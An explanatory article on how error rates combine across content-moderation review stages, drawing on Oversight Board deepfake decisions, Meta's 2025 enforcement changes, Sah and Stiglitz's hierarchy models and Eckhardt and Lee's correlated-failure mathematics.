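# Error rates and independence of review stages in the enforcement of rules on AI-generated and AI-moderated content

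## What are the review stages, and what counts as an error?

Content moderation means checking posts, images, videos and adverts against a platform's rules and acting on those that break them. Large platforms rarely settle a difficult case with a single check. Software screens the post, a human reviewer may look at it, specialists may look again, a user may appeal, and occasionally a body outside the company makes the final decision. Each check is a stage, in which a person, a team or an AI system examines the case and gives its own verdict. Platforms add stages so that later ones can catch earlier errors. How much this helps depends on how often each stage errs and on whether the stages err on the same cases.

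AI is involved in content moderation in two ways. Some rules concern content that people make with AI. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, addressed such rules in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* and called on the company to do more to help users identify AI-generated material. Other rules, on nudity, fraud or hate speech, apply to any post, however it was made, and AI systems help enforce them. Either can occur without the other, since a person can judge a deepfake (a realistic fabricated recording of a real person) without software, and a classifier can remove an ordinary photograph. Often, though, the same chain of review involves both, and software determines whether a person reviews an AI-generated video.

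### The path of one video

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a close-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Another user said the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The Oversight Board describes the history of the post in its 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*.

The first stage was automated detection. The day after the upload, a Meta system that looks for content likely to go viral and harm individuals flagged the post. Such a system can queue a post for human review, but this one did not give the video enough priority, and nobody reviewed it. (Meta has since announced that it will use more advanced AI for enforcement.) Automated tools can also act without human review. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*,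 Meta's software flagged a manipulated protest video as possible misinformation, lowered its visibility for users outside the United States and added it to a queue for fact-checkers, who never reached it.

Meta's "at-scale reviewers" carry out the first human review. They can act on a post or leave it up, but only under the rules Meta lets them apply. Meta reserves other rules for specialised teams, so at-scale reviewers must escalate any case that depends on one of those rules, which means passing it to the next stage instead of closing it. Two users reported the Instagram video as pornography a few days after it appeared, but neither report reached a reviewer.

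The division of powers between ordinary reviewers and specialists can by itself decide whether a post stays up. The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* concerns a 2024 Facebook post in which a fabricated Ronaldo Nazário, the retired Brazilian footballer, urged people to download a game. The post was viewed more than 600,000 times and reported more than 50 times. Meta forbids users to pose as a famous person to defraud others, but only its specialised teams may enforce that rule, so an ordinary reviewer could not have used it to remove the video, however obvious the fraud. Meta said that ordinary reviewers in different regions might interpret "fake persona" differently. The Board replied that the mismatch between voice and lips was obvious, and that reserving the rule for specialists made such posts more likely to stay up.

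A user who disagrees with an outcome can appeal inside the company. One of the two people who had reported the Instagram video did so, and again nobody reviewed it. Sometimes a human first sees a case on appeal. Atlanta Black Star wrote that when a user reported an altered video of President Biden as hate speech, Meta closed the report automatically, and a human reviewed the video only after the user appealed. The reviewer found no violation.

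Meta's subject matter experts examined the Instagram video only after the Board raised the case with the company. These experts have the widest powers of any reviewers inside Meta, since they can apply the reserved rules as well as exceptions such as the allowance for newsworthy content. They concluded that the video broke no rule requiring removal and restricted it to adults.

The Board, the last stage, overruled them and ordered Meta to take the video down. Meta set up the Board in 2020. According to PetaPixel's *Meta’s Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026), the Board's decisions on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. In another deepfake case, Meta promised in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) to comply within seven days and to act on identical posts in the same context where technically and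 operationally possible.

The Instagram video had five chances of a review, but only the specialists and the Board gave a verdict, and their verdicts contradicted each other. At the other stages, the default outcome applied, which is whatever happens to a case that no reviewer reaches in time. For this post, the default was to stay online. Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the Board has since asked Meta to prioritize AI content when users report it.

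European Union law gives users several ways to challenge a moderation decision. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to tell users when they remove or restrict content and to explain why, in what the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* calls a statement of reasons. The user can then complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not rely solely on automation to decide the complaint. Next, the user can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator, although its decisions do not bind the platform. Users can go to court at any point. People who reported a post that stayed up have the same options, which matters because a platform can err by leaving content up as well as by removing it.

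### Two kinds of error

A wrongful removal, which platforms also call a false positive, is action against content that breaks no rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is content that breaks a rule and stays up.

Usage of "false negative" varies. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, from 2022, uses it only for violating content that a review failed to recognise, and counts content that nobody detected under the broader heading of under-enforcement. In that narrow sense, the Instagram video became a false negative only when Meta's specialists cleared it, although it had been online since September. The distinction affects measurement, because re-checking reviewers' decisions could not have found the video before there was a decision to re-check. The term "missed violation" covers both content that reviewers wrongly cleared and content that nobody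 detected.

Platforms do not weigh wrongful removals and missed violations equally, and Meta's cross-check review guards only against wrongful removals. When Meta's first assessment identifies a listed user's post as a violation, the post stays up while further human reviewers look at it. Since late 2021, Meta has also sent some posts through cross-check because of their content, regardless of who posted them. Cross-check cannot find violations that the first assessment missed. Meta told the Board that it preferred under-enforcement for cross-checked content because of "the perception of censorship". The opposite preference is just as defensible elsewhere. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, gives the example of imminent risk of serious physical harm, where a platform may reasonably accept several false positives for every false negative.

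Many outcomes don't fit neatly into either category, since a platform can also label a post, reduce its reach or limit its audience. Meta acted against the Instagram video by restricting it to adults, but the Board judged that Meta had still missed the violation. TSPA lists two further categories of error, wrong selection and technical error. Wrong selection would presumably cover a reviewer who removes the right post under the wrong rule.

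When the Board began the study for its cross-check opinion in late 2021, Meta said it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. The opinion points out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. The volume is now a historical figure, and the 99% was assumed rather than measured. The million is not broken down into wrongful removals and missed violations, and it excludes violating posts on which Meta never attempted enforcement.

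### Who decides what was correct

An error count compares decisions with a reference verdict, the answer treated as correct, which usually comes from an expert panel or an audit team. TSPA defines the error rate as the percentage of decisions that a quality process finds incorrect, and says that the existing review team, subject matter experts or dedicated quality reviewers may do the re-checking. A platform that switches from one of these groups to another may therefore see its error rate change even if the original reviewers' decisions stay the same.

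This worry is small where any competent person would give the same answer, but large in a case like the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fabricated video in which a Scottish Labour councillor seems to say that refugees are welcome even if they commit rape. Two people, including the councillor, reported it and later appealed, but no human reviewed it. When the Board raised the case, Meta found no violation because it read the words as accusing only some refugees. A majority of the Board read them as accusing refugees as a group of serious crime, and so considered the video hate speech. A minority thought the video attacked the politician's alleged views, and that the bar for removing it should be higher because it was political speech.

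If the majority's verdict is the reference, Meta missed a violation. If the minority's is, Meta applied its hate speech rule correctly, and removing the video under that rule would have been wrongful. The members also split over the rules on misinformation. Most wanted a "High Risk AI" label, some wanted a milder label, and others would have removed the video on that ground too. They disagreed even though all of them had studied the case at far greater length than a reviewer with a queue can.

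Reviewers can also disagree because they have different evidence. Meta told the Board that it would have removed the Instagram video if the woman in it had reported it, since her report would have clearly signaled that she did not consent. She had closed her account. Meta said its specialists had nothing to indicate that she was a real person, whereas the Board relied on what her friend had written in the appeal. A reference verdict therefore has to specify both how to read the rule and what information the reviewer should have had.

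A definition of error also has to specify which rules count. Suppose an at-scale reviewer had opened the Ronaldo video with no authority to apply the fake-persona rule, found nothing else wrong and left it up. That decision would be correct under the reviewer's instructions but a missed violation under Meta's full policy. A quality team that audits reviewers against their instructions would not record it as an error.

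When Koshy, Choi and colleagues wrote *Venire* (2024), they knew of only two studies that had tried to measure directly how often moderators disagree in ordinary work. Both asked moderators to judge comments from large Reddit communities, where volunteers enforce each community's rules. Two moderators who saw the same comment disagreed 23% of the time in one study (222 comments) and 13% in the other (134 comments), though the introduction to *Venire* gives the second figure as 16%. The moderators' verdicts differed more often from what had actually happened to the comments on the live site, at rates of 28% in one study and 26% in the other. These rates may not carry over to paid reviewers or to deepfakes, because the moderators were volunteers judging text.

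Disagreement of 23% is worse than it sounds, because two people who guess will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the share of judgements on which reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. The study with 23% disagreement (p = 0.77) reported a kappa of 0.46, which implies a pₑ of about 0.57. Moderators who answered at random, but removed and approved in the same proportions, would therefore have agreed on more than half of the comments.

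High agreement does not establish that reviewers are right, since people who misread a rule in the same way will agree with each other. In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023), Yang, Smart and Theron of Google therefore test separately how far reviewers agree and whether review teams differ systematically from a known correct answer. In their synthetic data, three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products. Agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on one question but only 0.09 on another, which they suspected was badly designed. Low agreement can result from a badly written rule as easily as from careless reviewers.

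Machine learning researchers met the same difficulty when they scored classifiers against labels from people who disagreed. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues addressed it in "The Disagreement Deconvolution" (2021, cited in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*), whose subtitle gives the aim as bringing performance metrics "in line with reality". Gordon also worked on jury learning. As Koshy and colleagues describe it, a jury learning model predicts each annotator's answer separately instead of the usual single majority label, and its users choose whose judgement should count. This approach still needs a reference verdict, but it makes the choice of one visible.

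### Two meanings of independence

When a platform calls a second review independent, it may mean organisational independence, which depends on who employs, directs and pays the reviewer. The Oversight Board is independent of Meta's enforcement teams in this sense, even though Meta founded it. European law has its own tests of independence for dispute settlement bodies.

Two review stages are conditionally independent if, among cases with the same correct answer, an error at one stage makes an error at the other no more and no less likely. The comparison is limited to cases with the same correct answer because two good reviewers will agree most of the time simply by being right. In a batch of videos that all break a rule, the condition holds if the second reviewer misses 20% of the videos the first missed and also 20% of those the first caught. If the second reviewer instead misses 70% of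 the videos the first missed and 10% of those the first caught, the condition fails, even if the two reviewers work for different employers.

Either kind of independence can exist without the other. Suppose a platform bans unlabelled AI-made clips of politicians. Its own reviewer judges each clip by watching it, and so does a reviewer at an outside body with a separate budget and management. The best fakes have no visible flaw, so both reviewers wrongly clear the same clips, even though they are organisationally independent.

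Now suppose the platform gives the same clips to two of its own employees, who share an office and a manager. One checks for a mismatch between voice and lips, and the other checks only the file's metadata for traces of an AI tool. If forgers who get the lips right are no more likely than others to strip the metadata, a miss by one employee doesn't change the chance that the other will miss too. Their errors are then conditionally independent on these clips, even though the employees are not organisationally independent. But a careful forger would probably fix both the lips and the metadata, and the two employees would then start to miss the same clips.

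## What would extra stages do to error rates if their mistakes were independent?

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly condemn 10% of innocent posts, and their errors are conditionally independent. The second reviewer then condemns 10% of the innocent posts that the first one condemned, so only 1% of innocent posts are condemned by both. That makes a second review attractive, but the probabilities of correct verdicts multiply in the same way, and whether a platform gains or loses depends on how it combines the verdicts. Real reviewers often make the same mistakes, so an extra stage usually changes error rates less, for better or worse, than independence implies.

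### The multiplication rules

In a unanimous-removal chain, a post comes down only if every stage finds a violation. Meta's cross-check works this way for posts by listed users. Let fᵢ be the probability that stage i condemns an innocent post, and mᵢ the probability that it misses a violation. An innocent post comes down only if all n stages get it wrong:

wrongful-removal rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

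A violation comes down only if all n stages get it right. Stage i detects it with probability 1 − mᵢ, so the chain detects it with a probability equal to the product of these detection rates, and misses it otherwise:

missed-violation rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) … (1 − mₙ)

In a unanimous-release chain, a post is published or stays up only if every stage clears it. A violation now gets through only if every stage misses it, while an innocent post needs every stage to be right. The formulas therefore swap places:

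missed-violation rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

wrongful-block rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

This example uses 100,000 posts, of which 2% break a rule, and three review stages that each wrongly flag 10% of the posts that follow the rules and miss 15% of violations. The rates are invented, but they make the sizes of the effects easy to compare.

| Arrangement | Wrongful removals or blocks, of 98,000 innocent posts | Missed violations, of 2,000 |
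|---|---|---|
| One stage | 9,800 (10%) | 300 (15%) |
| Three stages, unanimous removal | 98 (0.1%) | 772 (38.6%) |
| Three stages, unanimous release | 26,558 (27.1%) | about 7 (0.34%) |

Unanimous removal nearly eliminates wrongful removals but misses more than twice as many violations as a single reviewer would. Later stages review only the posts that earlier stages flagged, so they cannot catch violations that were already cleared, and they add some misses of their own. Unanimous release, by contrast, lets through about seven violations but blocks more than a quarter of all innocent posts.

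The trade-off also gets worse with each stage. In the unanimous-removal chain, the second stage spares 8,820 innocent posts and misses 255 additional violations, or about 35 posts spared for each extra miss. The third spares 882 and misses 217 more, or about 4 for each extra miss. A fourth would spare only 88 and miss another 184. A platform that was right to add a second reviewer could therefore easily be making a mistake by adding a fourth, even one as accurate as the others.

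The chains also require very different numbers of reviews. Most posts break no rules, and in a unanimous-removal chain the first stage clears most of them for good. The second stage sees 11,500 posts and the third only 2,425, for a total of about 114,000 reviews. In a unanimous-release chain, a cleared post must go on to the next stage, so the total is about 268,000. The smaller number of reviews gives a platform a reason to prefer unanimous removal that is unrelated to accuracy.

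### A reviewer who can decide either way

The stages reduce one kind of error while increasing the other because each stage has limited power. Suppose instead that two reviewers judge every post. If they agree, the platform follows them. If they disagree, it escalates the post to a third reviewer, who can remove it or leave it up.

With the same error rates as before, the first two reviewers disagree on 18% of innocent posts (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and 25.5% of violations (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), so the third reviewer gets 17,640 innocent posts and 510 violations. The third reviewer wrongly removes 1,764 of the innocent posts. The first two have already agreed to remove another 980, so the total is 2,744 wrongful removals, or 2.8%. The three reviewers miss about 122 violations, or 6.1%. Both error rates are well below those of a single reviewer, which neither unanimous chain could achieve.

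Meta uses a similar arrangement when it measures its own accuracy. Two people may label a sampled post, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models organisations of people and AI agents. It includes a gate that keeps a proposed decision only if all the relevant reviews agree with it. Otherwise, a separate human makes the final decision.

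Escalation still misses the mistakes that the first two reviewers share, because a post goes to the third reviewer only when they disagree. The first two wrongly agree on 980 innocent posts and 45 violations, and these would be the only errors left if the third reviewer never erred. Shared mistakes are therefore especially damaging under escalation.

A platform can also let one reviewer decide which cases to escalate. This lowers error rates only if the reviewer has some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. If they escalated posts at random to an equally accurate colleague, the error rates would stay at 10% and 15%.

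Giving a later stage the power to reverse everything is not always better either. *Recursive Organization Improvement* also models a sequence in which the last reviewer's decision stands, with no vote. If that reviewer judges each post afresh and is no more accurate than the others, the result is again 10% and 15%, however many people looked at the post earlier. A final stage with full powers is worth having if it is more accurate than the earlier stages or has information they lack. Meta's specialists could meet this condition because of their wider powers, and so could the Oversight Board in the Instagram case, where it drew on evidence from the appeal.

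### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied the same problem in organisations that choose investments. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, they asked how an organisation's structure combines the errors people make when they reject good projects or accept bad ones. They compared hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one decision-maker can approve it.

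*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), also by Sah and Stiglitz, has the shortest derivation. If each of two people approves a given type of project with probability p, a hierarchy approves it with probability p². In a polyarchy, the second person reviews what the first rejects, so the probability is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). A polyarchy therefore accepts more projects than a hierarchy, both good and bad.

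If the "project" is removing a post, a hierarchy is a unanimous-removal chain, and a polyarchy is a unanimous-release chain, which removes the post as soon as one reviewer votes to remove it. If the project is publishing the post, the labels swap. The discussion-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows that a hierarchy whose members approve projects is equivalent to a polyarchy whose members veto them, apart from coordination costs.

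Hierarchy and polyarchy give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so which is better depends on those cases. In the worked example, two reviewers disagree about 17,640 innocent posts and 510 violations, or roughly 35 innocent posts for each violation. A platform that has to apply one rule to all of these posts should leave them up, unless it considers a missed violation at least 35 times as harmful as a wrongful removal.

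The ratio depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose the same reviewers check 100,000 posts reported by users, and half of these break a rule. They now disagree about 9,000 innocent posts and 12,750 violations, so even a platform that considers both errors equally harmful should remove the disputed posts. The best way to handle disagreements can therefore differ between two queues at the same company, even when the reviewers are equally accurate in both.

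*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the analysis to committees of n people, of whom at least k must approve. Raising k reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Sah and Stiglitz found that a majority rule is best when each member is equally likely to make either error and a project picked at random would on average break even. Neither condition holds in the moderation example, but their general formula still applies. It makes agreement between two of the three reviewers the best rule if a missed violation is between about 4 and 208 times as harmful as a wrongful removal. Below that range the platform should require all three to agree, and above it one vote should be enough to remove a post. (Two out of three is also what the tie-breaking arrangement produces, though it needs fewer reviews.)

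That range is wide, which helps a platform that cannot put an exact value on either error. It is also a reason to doubt that removing content only when all three reviewers agree is often the best choice, because a platform would have to regard a missed violation as less than about four times as bad as a wrongful removal. That may be true of mild profanity, but it is hard to believe of a scam advert that hundreds of thousands of people might see.

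Sah and Stiglitz also showed that more complicated structures can reduce both errors. Suppose two pairs of reviewers consider each post, and the post comes down if both members of either pair condemn it. A pair condemns an innocent post 1% of the time and a violation 72.25% of the time. Together, the two pairs wrongly remove about 2% of innocent posts, or 1,950, and miss 7.7% of violations, or 154. In principle, enough layers of this kind would eliminate error if reviewers do better than chance and their errors are independent. Sah and Stiglitz said that only the cost of decision-making prevents this. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) links this result to later work by Christensen and Knudsen, who studied structures between pure hierarchy and pure polyarchy and found that these also require consulting more decision-makers.

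All these calculations assume that reviewers behave the same way wherever they sit in the chain. The 1985 discussion paper instead lets each decision-maker choose how strict to be. Under its assumptions, members of a hierarchy approve more readily than members of a polyarchy, because someone else will check their approvals. In a unanimous-removal chain, each reviewer would likewise condemn more posts. If each stage wrongly condemned 15% of innocent posts and missed 10% of violations, the chain would wrongly remove 331 posts instead of 98 and miss 542 violations instead of 772. A platform that measured its reviewers working alone and multiplied the rates would therefore get both figures wrong. Reviewers wouldn't have to become careless for this to happen, because in the model a looser standard is a sensible response to knowing that another check follows.

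### The Swiss cheese model

Safety engineers often picture layered checks as slices of Swiss cheese. The psychologist James Reason proposed the model around 1990 to explain accidents in complex organisations. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm or an inspection, and the holes are its weaknesses, which change size and position over time. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up and let a hazard through. The holes can come from mistakes by people on the spot or from what Reason called latent failures, such as a poor design decision that does no visible harm for years.

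The picture explains well why several imperfect defences can be better than one. Its main weakness is that it does not specify how the holes are related. If holes cover 15% of each slice and are placed at random, a hazard passes through three slices 0.34% of the time, as in the unanimous-release chain. If the same flaw has put the holes in the same place in all three slices, a hazard passes through 15% of the time, and the second and third slices add no protection. Reason's latent failures make the second case quite plausible, because a single management decision can weaken many defences at once.

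People who use the model do not always agree on what its parts mean, either. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, recruited mostly through a healthcare quality conference and related websites. On average, they agreed with Perneger on 15.3 of 23 proposed interpretations of the slices, holes and other elements, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. Because the standard was his own reading, the result is clearer evidence of disagreement than of error. The disagreement still matters in practice because, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out, the assumptions built into an accident model influence what an investigation finds.

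The model is also hard to apply to content moderation because it includes only one kind of accident, in which something harmful gets through. If the hazard is a violating post, each new slice makes the platform safer, and the model leaves out the innocent posts that the slice also blocks. A second version could treat a wrongful removal as the hazard and each slice as a reviewer who might stop it, but it would leave out missed violations. A reader of either version could easily conclude that another review stage can only help.

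### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the confidence its automated systems need before they remove a post and, in some cases, began requiring several layers of review first. Both changes make it harder to remove content, so one would expect fewer wrongful removals and more missed violations.

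Meta reported that its wrongful removals fell. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large-scale spam. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the US reduction as more than 75% "on a weekly basis".

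It is less clear whether these percentages measure the number of mistakes or the share of removals that were mistaken. The difference matters because Meta was also removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals fell by as much as 50%, including those for hateful content and bullying. If a platform halves its removals without becoming more accurate, it also halves its mistaken removals. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, made a similar criticism, describing the improvement as a by-product of less proactive enforcement.

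Later in the year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a global precision (the share of removals that were correct) of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. A 75% fall in the error rate would have taken the December 2024 estimate of 10–20% down to 2.5–5%, but about one removal in ten was still wrong worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. The discrepancy may have arisen because enforcement in the United States had become much more accurate than elsewhere, because much of the 75% fall came from removing fewer posts, or because Meta calculated the figures differently.

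Precision also doesn't measure missed violations. The three-stage unanimous-removal chain in the worked example removes 1,326 posts, 1,228 of them correctly, for a precision of 93%. That is slightly higher than Facebook's precision, but the chain misses 38.6% of violations.

Meta also publishes prevalence, an estimate of the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. Prevalence stayed roughly the same for most types of violation. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook changed more, and explanations for the change varied.

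| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected how samples were labelled |
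| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The entry for the second quarter of 2025 is the best evidence for the trade-off, because Meta said that efforts to reduce mistakes had increased the amount of violent content people saw, even though it had reason to present its new policy as a success. It then took further steps to counter the increase, including improving its enforcement guidance.

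The column does not show that the new policy caused the whole tripling. People label the samples from which Meta estimates prevalence, so a change in their training can alter the figure even if the content stays the same. Before the policy change, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) had already attributed a rise in the same category to better training for labellers. The most recent figure may also reflect a change in measurement, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in the next reports.

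An outside count looks much worse than Meta's. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. But the Center may consider some comments hateful that don't break Meta's rules, so both figures could be accurate.

Even if all the figures were reliable, they would not be enough to determine how much the extra reviewers contributed. A stricter filter and an additional reviewer both reduce wrongful removals and increase missed violations. Each contributes one factor to the wrongful-removal rate in the multiplication rule, so a change in either factor could halve the rate. An independent reviewer from the worked example would stop 90% of the wrongful removals they saw, so Meta could have halved its mistakes by sending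 about 56% of its removals to such a reviewer and changing nothing else. It could also have halved them with stricter filters alone.

Raising a filter's threshold holds back doubtful posts, so the posts that reach reviewers are more likely to break a rule, and reviewers may make different mistakes on them. In the same period, Meta also audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes, gave some classifiers additional signals, and relied more on user reports for less serious violations. It also started using large language models to take posts out of human review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. In a unanimous-removal chain, this adds a stage that can only stop a removal.

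To separate the effects, Meta would have to hold its thresholds fixed, send a random selection of flagged posts to a second reviewer, and compare the rates of both kinds of error for those posts with the rates for the remaining posts. Its integrity reports contain no such comparison.

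## Why do separate reviewers make the same mistakes?

Even reviewers who work for different companies and never communicate can make the same mistakes, because they judge the same posts and some posts are harder than others. Two reviewers may both condemn an innocent joke that reads like a threat. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make aircraft and nuclear reactors safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. The same mathematics applies to content review with little change.

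### Hard posts and shared errors

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied systems that run several versions of a program and follow the majority. For each possible input, they considered the probability that a programmer randomly chosen from all those who might have written the program would produce a version that fails on it. The equivalent for content review is the probability θ that a randomly chosen reviewer gets a particular post wrong. This probability is close to 0 for an obvious post and may be 0.4 or more for a misleading one.

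Suppose a platform picks two reviewers separately and they do not communicate. On any single post their errors are independent, so both get it wrong with probability θ². The share of posts that both get wrong is the average of θ² over all the posts. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

probability that both err = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The mean of θ is the reviewers' ordinary error rate, and its square is the figure that the multiplication rule gives. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from post to post. Since a variance cannot be negative, the two reviewers never make fewer shared errors than independence implies, and they match it only if all posts are equally hard. (Innocent posts and violations each need their own calculation, with their own mean and variance.)

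Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another. If the two sets are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins do not affect each other, but seeing one tail is a reason to suspect the conditions that favour tails, and so to expect a second. Similarly, a reviewer's error is evidence that the post is hard, which makes an error by the next reviewer more likely.

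Eckhardt and Lee showed that reviewers who rarely err are not necessarily close to independent. In one of their invented examples, every programmer gets about 99% of inputs right and the average version fails only twice in 10,000 runs, but the failures cluster on a small number of hard inputs. As a result, five versions that vote fail only about a hundred times less often than one version, and it would take 17 versions to bring failures below one in a billion. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to reach that level, and they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often than one.

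A program always fails on the same inputs, but a reviewer may misjudge a post today that they would have judged correctly yesterday. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes Hughes's model of hardware failures, which fits people better. If one of two identical pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for any pump of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. The formula is the same, with the circumstances of each use in place of the input. For reviewers, θ can therefore cover the circumstances in which a post arrives as well as its content.

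### The three-stage example with hard posts

In the earlier example, each of three stages wrongly flagged 10% of innocent posts and missed 15% of violations. Suppose those averages stay the same, but some posts are harder to judge than others. For 80% of innocent posts, each stage has a 2.5% chance of wrongly flagging the post, and for the other 20% the chance is 40%. For 80% of violations, each stage has a 5% chance of missing the violation, and for the other 20% the chance is 55%.

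For innocent posts, the variance of θ is 0.0225, so two stages both err on 3.25% of them (0.1² + 0.0225), instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. After one stage has wrongly flagged a post, the chance that the next stage also flags it is 32.5%, more than three times the average error rate. All three stages err on 1.28% of innocent posts, nearly all of them hard ones.

| Arrangement | Wrongful removals or blocks, independent errors | Wrongful removals or blocks, some posts harder | Missed violations, independent errors | Missed violations, some posts harder |
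|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Three stages, unanimous removal | 0.1% | 1.28% | 38.6% | 29.6% |
| Three stages, unanimous release | 27.1% | 21.5% | 0.34% | 3.34% |
| Two reviewers and a tie-breaker | 2.8% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 12.1% |

The unanimous-removal chain now takes down 1,256 of the 98,000 innocent posts instead of 98, but it misses only 592 of the 2,000 violations instead of 772. A violation stays up if even one stage misses it, so fewer stay up when the stages miss the same ones. The unanimous-release chain changes in the opposite way, missing more violations but removing fewer innocent posts. In both cases, correlation weakens the protection the chain was built to provide and reduces its side effect.

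The tie-breaking arrangement has no such offsetting benefit, and both its error rates roughly double or worse. It still makes fewer errors than a single reviewer, but its advantage is much smaller than it would be if the reviewers' errors were independent. The first two reviewers now make the same mistake more often, and when they agree, the post never reaches the tie-breaker. Many of the posts they disagree on are hard, so the tie-breaker is also likely to get them wrong.

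In the unanimous-removal chain, correlation makes a third stage more worthwhile. The third stage spares about 4 innocent posts for each additional violation it misses when errors are independent, but more than 16 with hard posts, because the first two stages leave more mistakes to correct. A platform that discovers its reviewers' errors are correlated should expect less from the whole chain, but it should not automatically remove the last stage.

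Majority voting increases errors on posts that most reviewers get wrong. On the hard violations, each reviewer errs 55% of the time, and a majority of three errs 57.5% of the time. A panel of five would miss 12.0% of all violations, slightly fewer than a panel of three, but a panel of seven would miss 12.2%. As the panel grew, the figure would approach 20%, which is worse than a single reviewer's 15%, because a large panel would misjudge almost every hard violation. Eckhardt and Lee found that adding versions of a program can also eventually make a system less reliable if more than half of programmers would fail on some inputs.

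When most reviewers disagree with the reference verdict on a post, they may share a mistake, but the verdict may also be wrong, or the rule may not mean what its writers intended. Adding reviewers cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Reviewers who find different posts hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same posts are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let different development methods produce different patterns of difficulty. If θ_A is the chance that a reviewer who uses method A errs on a post, and θ_B the chance for method B, then:

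probability that both err = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if posts that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other. It is zero if difficulty under the two methods is unrelated, and the multiplication rule is then right. If posts that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative, and both methods err on the same post less often than the multiplication rule predicts.

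In the worked example, each of two reviewers finds 20% of innocent posts hard. If these are the same posts, both reviewers err on 3.25% of all innocent posts. If the hard posts overlap only by chance, the figure is 1%, and if they do not overlap at all, it is 0.44%. Each reviewer's individual error rate is the same in all three cases, so checking each reviewer separately could not show which case applies.

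Negative covariance is hard to achieve. If one reviewer checks a clip's lips and another checks its metadata, the clips with the most convincing lips would need to have unusually revealing metadata, but a careful forger would make both convincing. Littlewood thought negatively correlated failures "may be very rare" in practice.

Two components of different types can still be more reliable together than two of the same type. Littlewood showed that if a pair of type A components is as reliable, on average, as a pair of type B, one of each is better than either pair. In his invented data set, both components failed 9.1% of the time in a type A pair, 7.6% in a type B pair and 6.6% in a mixed pair. If the failures had been independent, the mixed pair's figure would have been 2.9%, so mixing types achieved only part of the possible gain.

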